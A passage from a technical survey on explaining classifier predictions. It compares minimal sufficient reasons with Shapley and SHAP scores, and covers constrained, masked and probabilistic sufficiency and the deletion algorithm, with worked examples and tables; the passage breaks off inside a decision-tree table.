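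Both explanations are correct. The minimal reason shows which words the model needed to return 0.9 for this review. The scores show how much each word adds on average as the review is built up one word at a time, so they also depend on the model's outputs for incomplete versions of the review. "Nice" adds nothing to the output for the full review, but it raises the output in four of the six orderings. If "good" were deleted, the model would rely on "nice" instead.

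Some researchers have appealed to intuition to decide between minimal reasons and Shapley scores. Camburu and colleagues recount a user study from the paper that introduced SHAP. It described three people who score 5, 4 and 0 and together earn 5 units of money, matching the best score. All the participants divided the money into 3, 2 and 0, which is the Shapley answer. But Camburu and colleagues point out that the paper doesn't give the number of participants or their instructions. They conclude that users should choose which explanation to use, and need to know how the two differ.

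### What each explanation leaves out

Shapley scores can hide redundancy. The same film model gives 0.7 to "The movie was good, it was actually nice", with scores of 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", even though "nice" alone is enough to produce 0.7. A model that adds 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good" would have the same output and the same scores. Its only minimal reason would be {nice, good}, whereas the original model's is {nice}.

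Minimal reasons can leave out features that cancel out. Another of Camburu and colleagues' models adds up the sentiment about each aspect of a beer and caps the total at 1. One review praises an amazing appearance (+1) and a good smell (+0.6) but complains of a bad taste (−0.6), so the total is 1. Camburu and colleagues give the minimal reason as {amazing, appearance}, because those words alone produce a 1. This reason doesn't show that the model also used smell and taste. The Shapley scores reflect both, with 0.40 for "good" and −0.23 for "bad", but they don't show that the smell and taste cancel exactly.

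How much a minimal reason leaves out depends on how sufficiency is checked. Camburu and colleagues delete all the other words at once. A stricter check requires the output to stay the same whichever of the other words are deleted. The set {amazing, appearance} fails this check because deleting only "good" lowers the output to 0.4. Adding "good" and "smell" makes the set sufficient. The resulting minimal reason includes the good smell but still omits the bad taste, which can't help to guarantee a high score.

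### An irrelevant feature can have the highest score

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue that disagreements between Shapley scores and minimal reasons reveal a flaw in the scores. They think a feature should get a score of zero if and only if it is irrelevant, meaning that it appears in no minimal reason.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) give an example with four yes/no features in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. The output is 1 if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1, and 0 otherwise. This is like a door with a lockdown switch (x₁) and three keys (x₂, x₃ and x₄) that opens only if the switch is off and exactly one key is turned. In the instance (0,0,0,0), the switch is off and no key is turned, so the door is shut and the output is 0.

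The only minimal reason is {x₂, x₃, x₄}. If no key is turned, the door stays shut wherever the switch is set. If any key is free to turn, the door might open. The switch is therefore irrelevant to this instance.

To compute the scores, let v(S) be the average output over all settings of the features outside S. The effect of revealing the switch depends only on how many keys have already been revealed:

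| Keys already revealed | v without the switch | v with the switch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The switch is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so its score is the average of the four changes, 11/64 or about 0.1719. The four scores must add up to 0 − 3/16 = −0.1875. The keys are interchangeable, so each gets (−0.1875 − 0.1719)/3, or about −0.1198. The irrelevant switch has the largest absolute score.

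#### How general the effect is

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features:

| Disagreement between scores and relevance | Functions with at least one such instance |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score | 1.90% |

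These percentages overstate how common the problem is for individual predictions, because a function counts if any one of its 16 instances is affected. An irrelevant feature has the highest score in only 1,664 of the 1,048,544 instances (0.16%) and outscores a relevant one in at most about 10%.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that for any number of features from four up, there is a function and an instance for which an irrelevant feature has the highest score. Their construction amounts to adding more keys to the door. With nine keys, the same calculation gives the switch a score of about 0.099 and each key about −0.012, so the gap widens.

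They also prove lower bounds on the number of affected functions. With ten yes/no features, an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one in at least 2²⁴⁷ − 1 functions. This bound is a negligible share of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions. The proofs establish that the effect exists at every size, but not that it is common.

Trained models give more useful evidence of how common this disagreement is. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, trained decision trees on six small datasets with yes/no features and computed the exact Shapley scores. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one in 3.1% to 59.4% of instances, depending on the dataset. Later work found the same kind of disagreement in classifiers with more than two classes (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) and in regression models whose output changes smoothly (*SHAP scores fail pervasively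 even when Lipschitz succeeds*, 2024).

### Are these scores misleading?

The theorems prove that Shapley scores and relevance are different things. Whether the scores are misleading depends on what a reader takes them to mean. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) defines a score as misleading when it disagrees with relevance. That definition assumes the point in dispute, which is whether the scores should agree with relevance.

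No key would open the door with the lockdown switch on, so learning that the switch is off makes an open door more likely. The switch's positive score reflects this information, but a minimal reason for the door being shut cannot include it.

Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate a defence based on the sign of the score, and reply that the switch plays no role in keeping the door shut and that nobody needs to change it to open the door. Opposite signs also can't explain all the cases, because they find that in 11.65% of the four-feature functions, an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one of the same sign for at least one instance.

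Part of their complaint is about how others have promoted the scores. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote in a 2010 paper that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. Shapley's axioms guarantee this only for a feature that leaves v(S) unchanged for every S. An irrelevant feature can change the average output for some S, as the switch does, but it can never turn an insufficient set into a sufficient one. The quoted claim is therefore true only if "influence" means shifting the average output, not helping to guarantee the actual one.

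A feature can determine a prediction and still have a Shapley score of zero, so a zero score doesn't mean the feature has no effect. Létoffé and colleagues describe a model that returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it returns −½ if x₂ = 0 and 1½ if x₂ = 1. For the instance (1,1), the only minimal reason is {x₁}, but x₁ has a score of 0 and x₂ has a score of 0.25. Revealing x₁ first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, and revealing it after x₂ lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes cancel.

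Huang and Marques-Silva report that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023. *Communications of the ACM* later accepted a revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

### Shapley scores based on sufficiency

The same group has since narrowed its criticism. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that anyone could repair the scores and still compute them efficiently. By 2024, Létoffé and colleagues blamed the value function rather than Shapley's formula, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) also attributes the flaws solely to the choice of value function.

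The corrected scores use the Shapley formula with a different value function, in which v(S) is 1 if the feature set S is sufficient for the instance and 0 otherwise. A feature then provably gets a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

Adding a feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so none of the changes averaged in the Shapley score are negative, and they cannot cancel out. If a feature belongs to a minimal reason, the rest of that reason is insufficient without it, so the feature's score is positive. Conversely, suppose a feature's score is positive. Then adding it to some insufficient set makes that set sufficient. Any minimal reason within the enlarged set must contain the feature, because otherwise the original set would already have been sufficient.

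In the door example, the switch now scores 0 and each key scores 1/3. For the loan applicant whose minimal reasons are {age, purpose}, {credit} and {balance}, credit and balance score 5/12 each, and age and purpose score 1/12 each. The ranking is sensible because credit and balance are each sufficient alone.

However, the corrected scores still don't show whether features are redundant. Suppose a rule accepts anyone with at least one of three qualifications, and an applicant has all three. Each qualification is sufficient alone and scores 1/3. If turning any one of three keys opens a door, and none has been turned, each key also scores 1/3, although the door is only guaranteed to stay shut if all three are unturned. A reader needs the minimal reasons to tell whether any one feature is enough or all three are needed.

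The corrected scores can also be harder to compute. For some types of Boolean circuit, polynomial-time methods compute the usual scores, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected ones is NP-hard.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores by sampling orderings. For complex models, it checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, which gives a weaker guarantee. The paper compares nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, measuring the overlap between their top five features. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap ranged from 0.84 on the iris flower dataset to about zero on the digits.

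They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools. That seems too strong given the result for iris and the average of about 0.7 for another dataset. The comparison shows that changing the value function can completely change the ranking, but it can't show which ranking is more useful to people.

Létoffé and colleagues also respond to a recent defence of SHAP, which cites its demonstrated effectiveness, its role in discoveries published in leading journals, and the original paper's more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They reply that popularity doesn't establish rigor, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. They are right that citations can't show whether a score reflects a feature's relevance. But their theorems don't undermine a study that used SHAP only to find which features shift a model's output on average.

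### Do Shapley scores avoid the uniqueness problem?

In theory they do, once the value function is fixed. Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- The scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline v(∅).
- Two features that always make the same difference get the same score.
- A feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- If one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

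For example, the loan applicant's two smallest reasons are {credit} and {balance}. The corrected Shapley scores of these two features are equal, so using the scores doesn't require choosing one reason over the other.

In practice, the value function often depends on which background rows SHAP uses to fill in missing features. Suppose a model adds two 0/1 features, and both are 1 for the instance. The exact score of each feature is 1 minus its average in the background rows, so the feature that is 1 less often there ranks first. If each is 1 for about half the population, the ranking may depend on which 100 rows the software draws.

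Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP explanations vary with the choice of background data. They used four datasets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. To isolate the effect of the explainer, they kept the trained model and the instance fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a different set of 100 background rows. They compared every pair of runs for each instance.

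They counted two top-three lists as disagreeing if the lists differed by more than a baseline, which they obtained by randomly perturbing a shared ranking. The table shows results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, with randomly drawn background rows.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Comparisons where the top three disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
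| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

On Give Me Some Credit, even the top feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons. A more advanced way of choosing the background rows reduced this to 32.0%. The top feature was much more stable on German Credit and Diabetes, where the feature with the largest average score ranked first in about 96–97% of runs. Hwang and colleagues caution that some of the variation may come from how SHAP samples sets of features, not just from the background rows.

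The scores changed very little. When Hwang and colleagues measured the numerical distance between score vectors, the share of comparisons above the baseline rounded to 0%. But small changes can still reorder features with similar scores, and people usually read SHAP results as a ranking. Rankings could change even for confident predictions. In one example from German Credit, two runs produced top-three lists with no features in common for the same high-confidence loan denial.

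A ranking can be stable across reruns and still differ from the intended one. Summarising the background data with a few cluster centres made reruns agree much more often, but it also changed the value function. On Give Me Some Credit, 78% to 90% of the resulting top-three lists disagreed with those based on the full training data.

Even with a fixed value function, approximating Shapley scores can also cause errors. In their 2023 experiments with small decision trees, Huang and Marques-Silva found that SHAP ranked the features in the same order as the exact Shapley scores for only 3.53% of 3,200 instances.

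Using all the background data and every set of features would remove the randomness, but it takes a lot of computation. Even with 100 background rows, one run over the 9,000 test instances of Give Me Some Credit took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor. They recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the rankings vary. Enough computation gives a single set of scores for a chosen background, but it can't determine whether to report {credit} or {balance} as the loan applicant's minimal reason, because both are exactly correct.

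## Deciding which changes to the other features must be ruled out

Minimal reasons depend on which inputs are allowed, much as SHAP's rankings depend on the background rows that fill in for missing features. Freezing some features forces an output if every allowed input with those feature values gets that output. The claim that these features force the output is therefore neither true nor false until somebody specifies the allowed inputs.

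The lender in the earlier example accepts anyone with either a state guarantee (x₁) or both a steady income (x₂) and a clean credit record (x₃). The table gives the minimal reasons for an applicant who has all three, under five assumptions about the features outside the reason.

| What the other features may do | Minimal reasons |
|---|---|
| Take any values | {x₁}, {x₂, x₃} |
| Take any values, but everyone with a clean record has a steady income | {x₁}, {x₃} |
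| Switch to "no guarantee, no steady income, poor record" | {x₁}, {x₂, x₃} |
| Switch to "no guarantee, steady income, clean record" | the empty set |
| Vary at random, all combinations equally likely, with acceptance at least 75% of the time | {x₁}, {x₂}, {x₃} |

In the second row, freezing the clean record is enough because a clean record always comes with a steady income. In the fourth, the substitute values already describe an acceptable applicant, so nothing needs to be frozen. In the last row, if the steady income is frozen, the lender rejects only people with neither a guarantee nor a clean record, who make up a quarter of cases. With nothing frozen, the lender accepts only 62.5% of cases. The number of minimal reasons ranges from one to three across the rows, although the model and the applicant stay the same.

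### Every combination of values

Allowing every combination of the other features' values gives the strongest guarantee. A set that is sufficient over all inputs is also sufficient over any smaller collection of them, although it may no longer be minimal there. The guarantee therefore still holds if somebody later decides that certain inputs are unrealistic. The guarantee also requires no data about the population. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) describes strict sufficiency as particularly useful in safety-critical systems, where a single exception can matter.

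The drawback is that the sets can be huge. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) give an extreme example in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*. A model computes a weighted sum of 1,000 features, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1,250. The first feature has a weight of 1,000 and each of the others has a weight of 1. Every feature of the instance is 1. A sufficient set must contain the first feature, because the others add up to at most 999. It also needs at least 250 of the others. The smallest sufficient sets therefore have 251 features, and there are more than 10²⁴⁰ of them, because any 250 of the other 999 features will do. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite 1956 work by the psychologist George Miller for the view that more than nine features are probably too many for people.

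If a reason must hold for every combination of feature values, it must hold for impossible combinations too. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2023) gives the example of a classifier with two features, being a woman and being pregnant, that outputs 1 if either is true. For a man, the output is 0, and the only minimal reason over all combinations is {man, not pregnant}. "Not pregnant" is included only to rule out a pregnant man.

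With images, the problem is much worse, because most combinations of pixel values are noise and others are pictures of something else. A set of pixels that strictly forces the label "ladybug" would have to do so even if the other pixels showed a cat. Bassan, Eliav and Gur describe a common compromise, which is to allow only changes to the other pixels that stay within a small distance of the original image. That excludes the cat, but the reason now depends on the distance chosen. If no change that small can alter the output, the empty set is sufficient and the explanation contains no pixels.

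### Only inputs that obey known constraints

The obvious remedy for impossible inputs is to exclude them, so the guarantee only has to hold over possible ones. For the man in the example, {man} is then enough. Cooper and Amgoud prove that every minimal reason over all combinations of feature values contains at least one minimal reason over the possible inputs, so excluding impossible inputs can shorten a reason but never requires a longer one.

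However, excluding impossible inputs can also create new reasons. Suppose a clinic approves a drug for anyone who is not pregnant, and the patient is a man. If every combination of features is allowed, the only minimal reason is {not pregnant}. Once pregnant men are excluded, {man} is sufficient too. Being a man then guarantees approval, even though the clinic's rule doesn't use the patient's sex. Cooper and Amgoud call reasons like this superfluous.

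There can be an enormous number of them. One of their examples works like an exam with 20 questions, where the data contain a yes/no feature for each answer and one more for "passed". A candidate passes by getting at least 10 answers right. The classifier returns "passed" and ignores the answers. Take a candidate who got everything right. Over all combinations, the only minimal reason is {passed}. Over the possible inputs, any 10 correct answers are also a minimal reason, which adds 184,756 more. (The paper prints a larger number because its formula chooses the 10 from all 21 features, but "passed" can't be one of them.)

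Cooper and Amgoud attribute this explosion in the number of reasons to ignoring constraints. But in the exam example, ignoring the constraint completely gives a single reason. The extra reasons appear when we use the constraint to exclude impossible inputs but ignore that it makes some reasons special cases of others.

#### Discarding reasons that cover less

Their solution is to compare how many people each reason applies to. The coverage of a set S is the collection of possible inputs that agree with the instance on S:

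$$\text{cov}(S)=\{\,z \text{ possible} : z_S = x_S\,\}$$

They keep a sufficient set only if no other sufficient set covers all the same cases and more. In the clinic example, {not pregnant} covers all men and all women who are not pregnant, while {man} covers only the men, so they drop {man}. In the exam example, {passed} covers everyone who passed, while a set of 10 answers covers only the candidates who got those 10 right, so {passed} is the only one of the 184,757 reasons that remains.

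Coverage can also break a tie between reasons of equal size. For a pregnant woman, the classifier that outputs 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant has two one-feature reasons, {woman} and {pregnant}. Every pregnant person in the data is a woman, so {woman} covers more and {pregnant} is redundant.

Comparing reasons by coverage doesn't always leave a single reason. The loan applicant from the first example had the reasons {credit} and {balance}. Some people share only the applicant's credit score and others share only the balance, so neither reason covers the other and both stay. When there are no constraints, Cooper and Amgoud's minimal coverage-based reasons are the same as the ordinary minimal reasons.

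Coverage also can't distinguish between two features that always have the same value. Even if the model uses only x₁, {x₁} and {x₂} cover the same inputs. Cooper and Amgoud's last definition keeps one reason from each group with identical coverage. This shortens the list, but the choice within a group is arbitrary, so it doesn't show which feature the model uses.

Checking coverage takes a lot of computation because it means comparing a candidate with all the other sufficient sets. Cooper and Amgoud therefore also study versions that check only a sample of inputs, such as a dataset. These are much easier to compute, but they no longer guarantee that the explanations of different decisions are coherent with one another. For example, if no row in a sample has both x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the sample may support "x₁ = 1 guarantees acceptance" for one person and "x₂ = 1 guarantees rejection" for another.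 These rules contradict each other for a new applicant who has both values.

The approach also assumes that someone knows the constraints. This is reasonable for a table of patient data, but nobody can list the rules that separate possible photographs from impossible ones.

### Masking the other features

For images and text, the usual approach is to replace every feature outside S with a fixed stand-in value, called a mask. If m is the fully masked input, S is sufficient when

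$$f(x_S,\,m_{\bar S})=f(x)$$

Checking whether a set of features is sufficient with a fixed mask takes one run of the model, and it works for any model, even one whose internals are secret. Finding a smallest sufficient set is also easier with a fixed mask. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that, for a neural network, this search is NP-complete with a fixed mask but Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the output must stay the same for every input within a given distance.

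*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) calls its version a "sufficient input subset", a minimal set of features that keeps the model's confidence in the decision above a chosen threshold when all other features are masked. The method masks each feature by replacing it with its average value in the data. Sampling values from the data would be slower and would give different answers on different runs. Zeros, another popular mask, shifted the predictions more than averages did, which suggests that zeros carried information for the models. If an input with every feature set to its average gets the same decision, the method returns no explanation, much like the empty set in the lending table.

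Carter, Mueller and colleagues find multiple subsets by masking each one they find and searching the remaining features, until those features no longer support the decision. The subsets therefore never overlap, which keeps the list short but can hide alternatives. Suppose a model needs any two of three words, and a review contains all three. Each pair is a minimal subset, so there are three, but masking the first pair leaves only one word. The method therefore returns one subset, and a reader could wrongly conclude that no others exist.

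#### Causal explanations of images

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, reach almost the same definition from the theory of actual causality, which analyses what it means for one event to cause another. They treat each pixel as either visible or masked, and define an explanation as a minimal set of visible pixels that is enough to produce the original class. Their tool, ReX, finds sufficient sets that are only approximately minimal. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, these sets averaged 3.3% of the image for the network ResNet50, 2.9% for ConvNeXt and 16.9% for a vision transformer.

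The definition treats the switches as independent, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated. Chockler and colleagues reply that correlated pixels don't cause one another. If somebody steps in front of the camera, the pixels they cover change and the others don't. That is a good argument for counting a partly covered photograph as a possible input. It is less convincing for a photograph with 97% of its pixels blanked out, because no camera would produce one and the model's training data probably included none.

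A set of pixels that produces a class under one mask may not produce it when more of the image is visible. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found a small set of pixels that ResNet50 classifies as "ladybug" when the rest of the photograph is masked. Revealing a few more pixels (10 or 20; the paper gives both numbers) changes the class to "eft", a young newt. When all the pixels are visible, the class is "ladybug" again.

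Under strict sufficiency, adding features to a sufficient set always keeps it sufficient, but with a mask, adding features can make the set insufficient. Testing the removal of one feature at a time is therefore not enough to establish minimality with a mask, because removing any single pixel may change the class even though removing several at once would restore it.

#### When causal and abductive explanations coincide

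Kelly and Chockler also prove that causal explanations and abductive explanations (another name for minimal reasons) are the same under three conditions. The features must be causally independent, so that setting one never changes another. The classifier must not be constant. Most importantly, the explanation must hold in every context, where a context is a complete assignment of values to the features. Setting the explanation's features to their values in the instance must then produce the class in every context, which is the strict sufficiency condition stated in causal terms.

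The proof is correct, but it applies to a stronger kind of explanation than masking tools compute. An explanation based on one mask holds in one context and can fail in another, as the ladybug example shows. Kelly and Chockler present causal explanations as having the formal properties of logic-based ones while being efficient to compute for any image classifier. But no single explanation fully has both benefits, because they prove that the exact versions are intractable, and their fast algorithm, which takes about six seconds per image on ResNet50, only approximates them.

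#### Accurate predictions with 95% of the pixels masked

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) showed how strange masked reasons can be. They studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "airplane" and "bird". For each image, they masked pixels one by one, each time choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its original prediction. They kept the last 5% of the pixels and set the rest to the average colour.

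| Network | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | Retrained on selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% |

The first three columns of numbers give the test accuracy of networks trained on ordinary images. These networks did almost as well with 5% of the pixels as with all of them, and were slightly more confident. Four people classifying 100 of the 5% images got 19.2% right on average, compared with about 94% for people looking at full CIFAR-10 images. Carter, Jain and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a model finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that look meaningless to people.

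Carter, Jain and colleagues tested whether erratic behavior on masked images could explain this result by training new networks on only the selected pixels. The new networks also accurately classified new test images from their selected pixels alone. The researchers concluded that these pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset.

The retraining result is weaker evidence than it looks. A network that had seen the whole image chose which pixels to keep so as to preserve its own prediction, including for the test images. A second network could therefore infer that prediction from the pattern of surviving pixels. Retraining on a random 5% of the pixels, where no such leak is possible, gave only 50% to 54% accuracy. That is well above the 10% expected from guessing, so sparse pixels do contain some real information, but it is far below 95%.

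The selected pixels were also specific to one trained network. A second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, had an accuracy of 25.8% when given the pixels selected for the first. Even for a single network, the selection depended on the method. In ResNet20, the selected pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the image because of how the algorithm broke ties, and a faster version of the algorithm selected different pixels that were also sufficient.

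A masked reason is a true statement about how one network responds to one kind of mostly blank image. It may help to find shortcuts the network has learned, such as recognising a pizza by its plate, which Carter, Jain and colleagues observed in an ImageNet model. But it doesn't guarantee that the network would give the same answer if the blank area contained something else.

More recently, Bassan, Eliav and Gur tried to make masked inputs less unfamiliar to the model by including them in training. Their network outputs both a prediction and a set of features meant to be sufficient for it. During training, the network processes each input a second time with the features outside that set masked. The training penalises it for changing its prediction and for choosing a large set. But the method can't explain an existing model without retraining it, and the penalty encourages sufficiency without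 guaranteeing it.

### Keeping the output with probability at least δ

The last option is to tolerate some exceptions. A set S is δ-sufficient for an instance x if

$$\Pr_{z\sim D}\big(f(z)=f(x)\;\big|\;z_S=x_S\big)\ \ge\ \delta,$$

where D is a probability distribution over inputs. In words: among random inputs that share the frozen values, at least a fraction δ get the same output. (Bassan, Eliav and Gur write the threshold as 1 − δ, so a small δ in their paper is a strict requirement.)

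This can make an explanation much shorter. In the model with 1,000 features, strict sufficiency required 251 of them. If we instead freeze only the first feature and set each of the others to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, the output stays at 1 unless fewer than 250 of those 999 features are 1. On average, about 500 will be. Subercaseaux and colleagues conclude that the first feature alone is 0.999999-sufficient. The ties also disappear, because no other single feature comes close to that level of sufficiency.

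They also prove that, for any δ below 1, there are linear models in which raising δ by a tiny amount multiplies the size of the smallest set by almost the square root of the number of features. A bank that chooses δ = 0.95 may therefore get a far longer explanation than one that chooses 0.949. Subercaseaux and colleagues suggest letting the algorithm pick a threshold within a small margin of the requested one, since a customer is unlikely to care about the difference.

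The customer may care more about the distribution. In the lending table, {x₂} was 0.75-sufficient because every combination was equally likely. In the lender's actual population, only one applicant in 100 has a guarantee, so freezing a steady income leads to acceptance just 50.5% of the time. Even with the right distribution, δ doesn't identify the exceptions. A 0.95-sufficient reason could be wrong for every applicant over 70 if they make up less than 5% of the people it covers.

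#### Why adding a feature can lower the probability

Suppose an applicant has a guarantee and a steady income but a poor credit record. If all combinations of the other features are equally likely, freezing the income gives a 75% chance of acceptance. If we also freeze the poor record, only a guarantee can secure the loan, so the chance falls to 50%. This cannot happen with strict sufficiency, which requires the prediction to hold for every combination of the features outside the set, so freezing more of them cannot make the set insufficient.

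An example in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* shows why this makes minimal sets hard to find. It amounts to a function of three yes/no features that outputs 0 if exactly two of them are 1 and 1 otherwise, so its output for the instance (1,1,1) is 1.

| Number of features frozen | Probability that the output is 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5/8 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 |

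Let δ be 5/8. The full set passes, and removing any one feature makes it fail, so a procedure that removes features one at a time would stop there and report all three features. But the empty set also passes, so it is the only minimal set. To find it, a search has to go through sets that fail.

The paper proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimal δ-sufficient set for every decision tree and every δ. By contrast, strict minimal reasons for trees are easy to find. The difficulty comes from the number of sets to search, not from computing the probabilities, which is also easy for a tree. There are exceptions, such as monotone trees, for which removing features one at a time works again, even though adding an unfavourable feature can still lower the probability.

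#### Global sets are no longer unique

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines a global version by averaging over instances. A set S is globally δ-sufficient if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\Pr_{z\sim D}\big(f(z)=f(x)\;\big|\;z_S=x_S\big)\Big]\ \ge\ \delta.$$

Equivalently, if x is drawn at random and z is then drawn from the inputs that share x's values on S, the two must get the same output with probability at least δ.

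Unlike the probability for a single instance, this average never falls when S grows. Take a group of inputs that share their values on S, and let p be the fraction with output 1. Two random members of the group get the same output with probability p² + (1 − p)². Adding another feature to S splits the group into smaller ones. Because p² + (1 − p)² is convex, the average over the smaller groups is at least as high as the value for the whole group. Removing features one at a time therefore finds a minimal global set, and the paper shows that this takes polynomial time for decision trees.

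But there may be several such sets. Strict global sets are unique when every combination of values is allowed, and this uniqueness can fail as soon as δ is below 1. Let the function be "x₁ or x₂", with all four inputs equally likely, and let δ be 0.75:

- If S is {x₁}, the outputs always match when x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, each output depends on a separate coin toss for x₂, so they match half the time. The average is 0.75.
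- If S is {x₂}, the average is also 0.75, by symmetry.
- If S is empty, both outputs are 1 with probability 9/16 and both are 0 with probability 1/16, so the average is only 0.625.

So {x₁} and {x₂} are both minimal, although they share no features. The uniqueness proof for strict sets fails here because each of its two steps between inputs can now change the output with probability 0.25. The overlap of the two sets, the empty set, therefore falls below the threshold. Choosing the smallest set doesn't give a unique answer either, because both contain one feature.

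## Finding one minimal reason

Given the set of allowed inputs, a short loop can find a minimal reason. Only the sufficiency check inside the loop depends on the classifier. This check is trivial for a decision tree but can be infeasible to compute for a neural network.

### The deletion algorithm

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, date the approach to 1991, when researchers used it to locate conflicting constraints in linear programs. It takes an instance and a list of the features in some order:

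1. Start with C, the set of all features.
2. Take the next feature i on the list.
3. Check whether C without i is sufficient.
4. If it is, remove i from C. If not, keep i.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list ends, then return C.

The result is always a minimal reason. It is sufficient because the loop removes a feature only after a successful check. To see that it is minimal, take any feature i in the final set. When the loop reached i, the set C without i was insufficient. Later steps only made C smaller, and a subset of an insufficient set is insufficient too, so the final set without i is also insufficient. (This proof fails with a fixed mask or a probability threshold, for the reasons given earlier.)

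The loop needs one check per feature, so an image with 784 pixels takes 784 checks. Starting from a smaller sufficient set, if one is available, reduces the number of checks. For a decision tree, the features on the instance's path form such a set. Testing features in batches can also save checks. VeriX+, a tool for explaining neural networks, frees half of the untested features at once and splits the batch only if the check fails. Boumazouza and colleagues note that this gives the same answer as the one-by-one loop with fewer checks.

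### The order of the features decides the answer

*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* uses a decision tree that separates Cattleya orchids from other orchids by four yes/no features: fragrant flowers (x₁), one or two leaves (x₂), large flowers (x₃) and sympodial growth (x₄), in which each new shoot grows from the base of an older one. The tree classifies an orchid as Cattleya when x₄ = 1 and either x₁ = 1 or both x₂ and x₃ are 1. *Sufficient Reasons*, a documentation page for the Python library PyXAI, builds the same tree in code.

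For a plant with all four properties, (1,1,1,1), the answer is yes. The table shows the deletion algorithm run on this plant in two orders.

| Step | Order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | Order x₂, x₁, x₃, x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {x₂, x₃, x₄} is sufficient, drop x₁ | {x₁, x₃, x₄} is sufficient, drop x₂ |
| 2 | {x₃, x₄} is not, keep x₂ | {x₃, x₄} is not, keep x₁ |
| 3 | {x₂, x₄} is not, keep x₃ | {x₁, x₄} is sufficient, drop x₃ |
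| 4 | {x₂, x₃} is not, keep x₄ | {x₁} is not, keep x₄ |
| Result | {x₂, x₃, x₄} | {x₁, x₄} |

Both results are minimal reasons, and the plant has no others. The algorithm returns {x₂, x₃, x₄} if x₁ comes before both x₂ and x₃, which happens in 8 of the 24 possible orders. The other 16 orders give {x₁, x₄}.

The loop can find any minimal reason if it tests the features in a suitable order. If it first tests all the features outside that reason, it drops them all and keeps the rest. The choice of order therefore determines which explanation the loop returns, even when that order is just the order of the columns in the table.

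A bad deletion order may not make the reason much longer. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* reports its 2021 experiments in detail for 12 datasets, and on 11 of them the median length of the reasons found by deletion equalled that of the smallest reasons. The trees for the "adult" dataset had almost 13,000 nodes and 3,000 yes/no conditions on average, but the median reason had only 16 conditions. More recent results for neural networks, described below, show larger differences.

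### Checking sufficiency in different models

#### Decision trees

A set S is sufficient if no leaf with a different class is reachable while the features in S keep their values. To check this, go through those leaves one by one and note where the path to each leaf disagrees with the instance. The orchid tree has seven "no" leaves:

| Path to a "no" leaf | Features on which (1,1,1,1) disagrees |
|---|---|
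| x₁=0, x₂=0 | x₁, x₂ |
| x₁=0, x₂=1, x₃=0 | x₁, x₃ |
| x₁=0, x₂=1, x₃=1, x₄=0 | x₁, x₄ |
| x₁=1, x₂=0, x₃=0, x₄=0 | x₂, x₃, x₄ |
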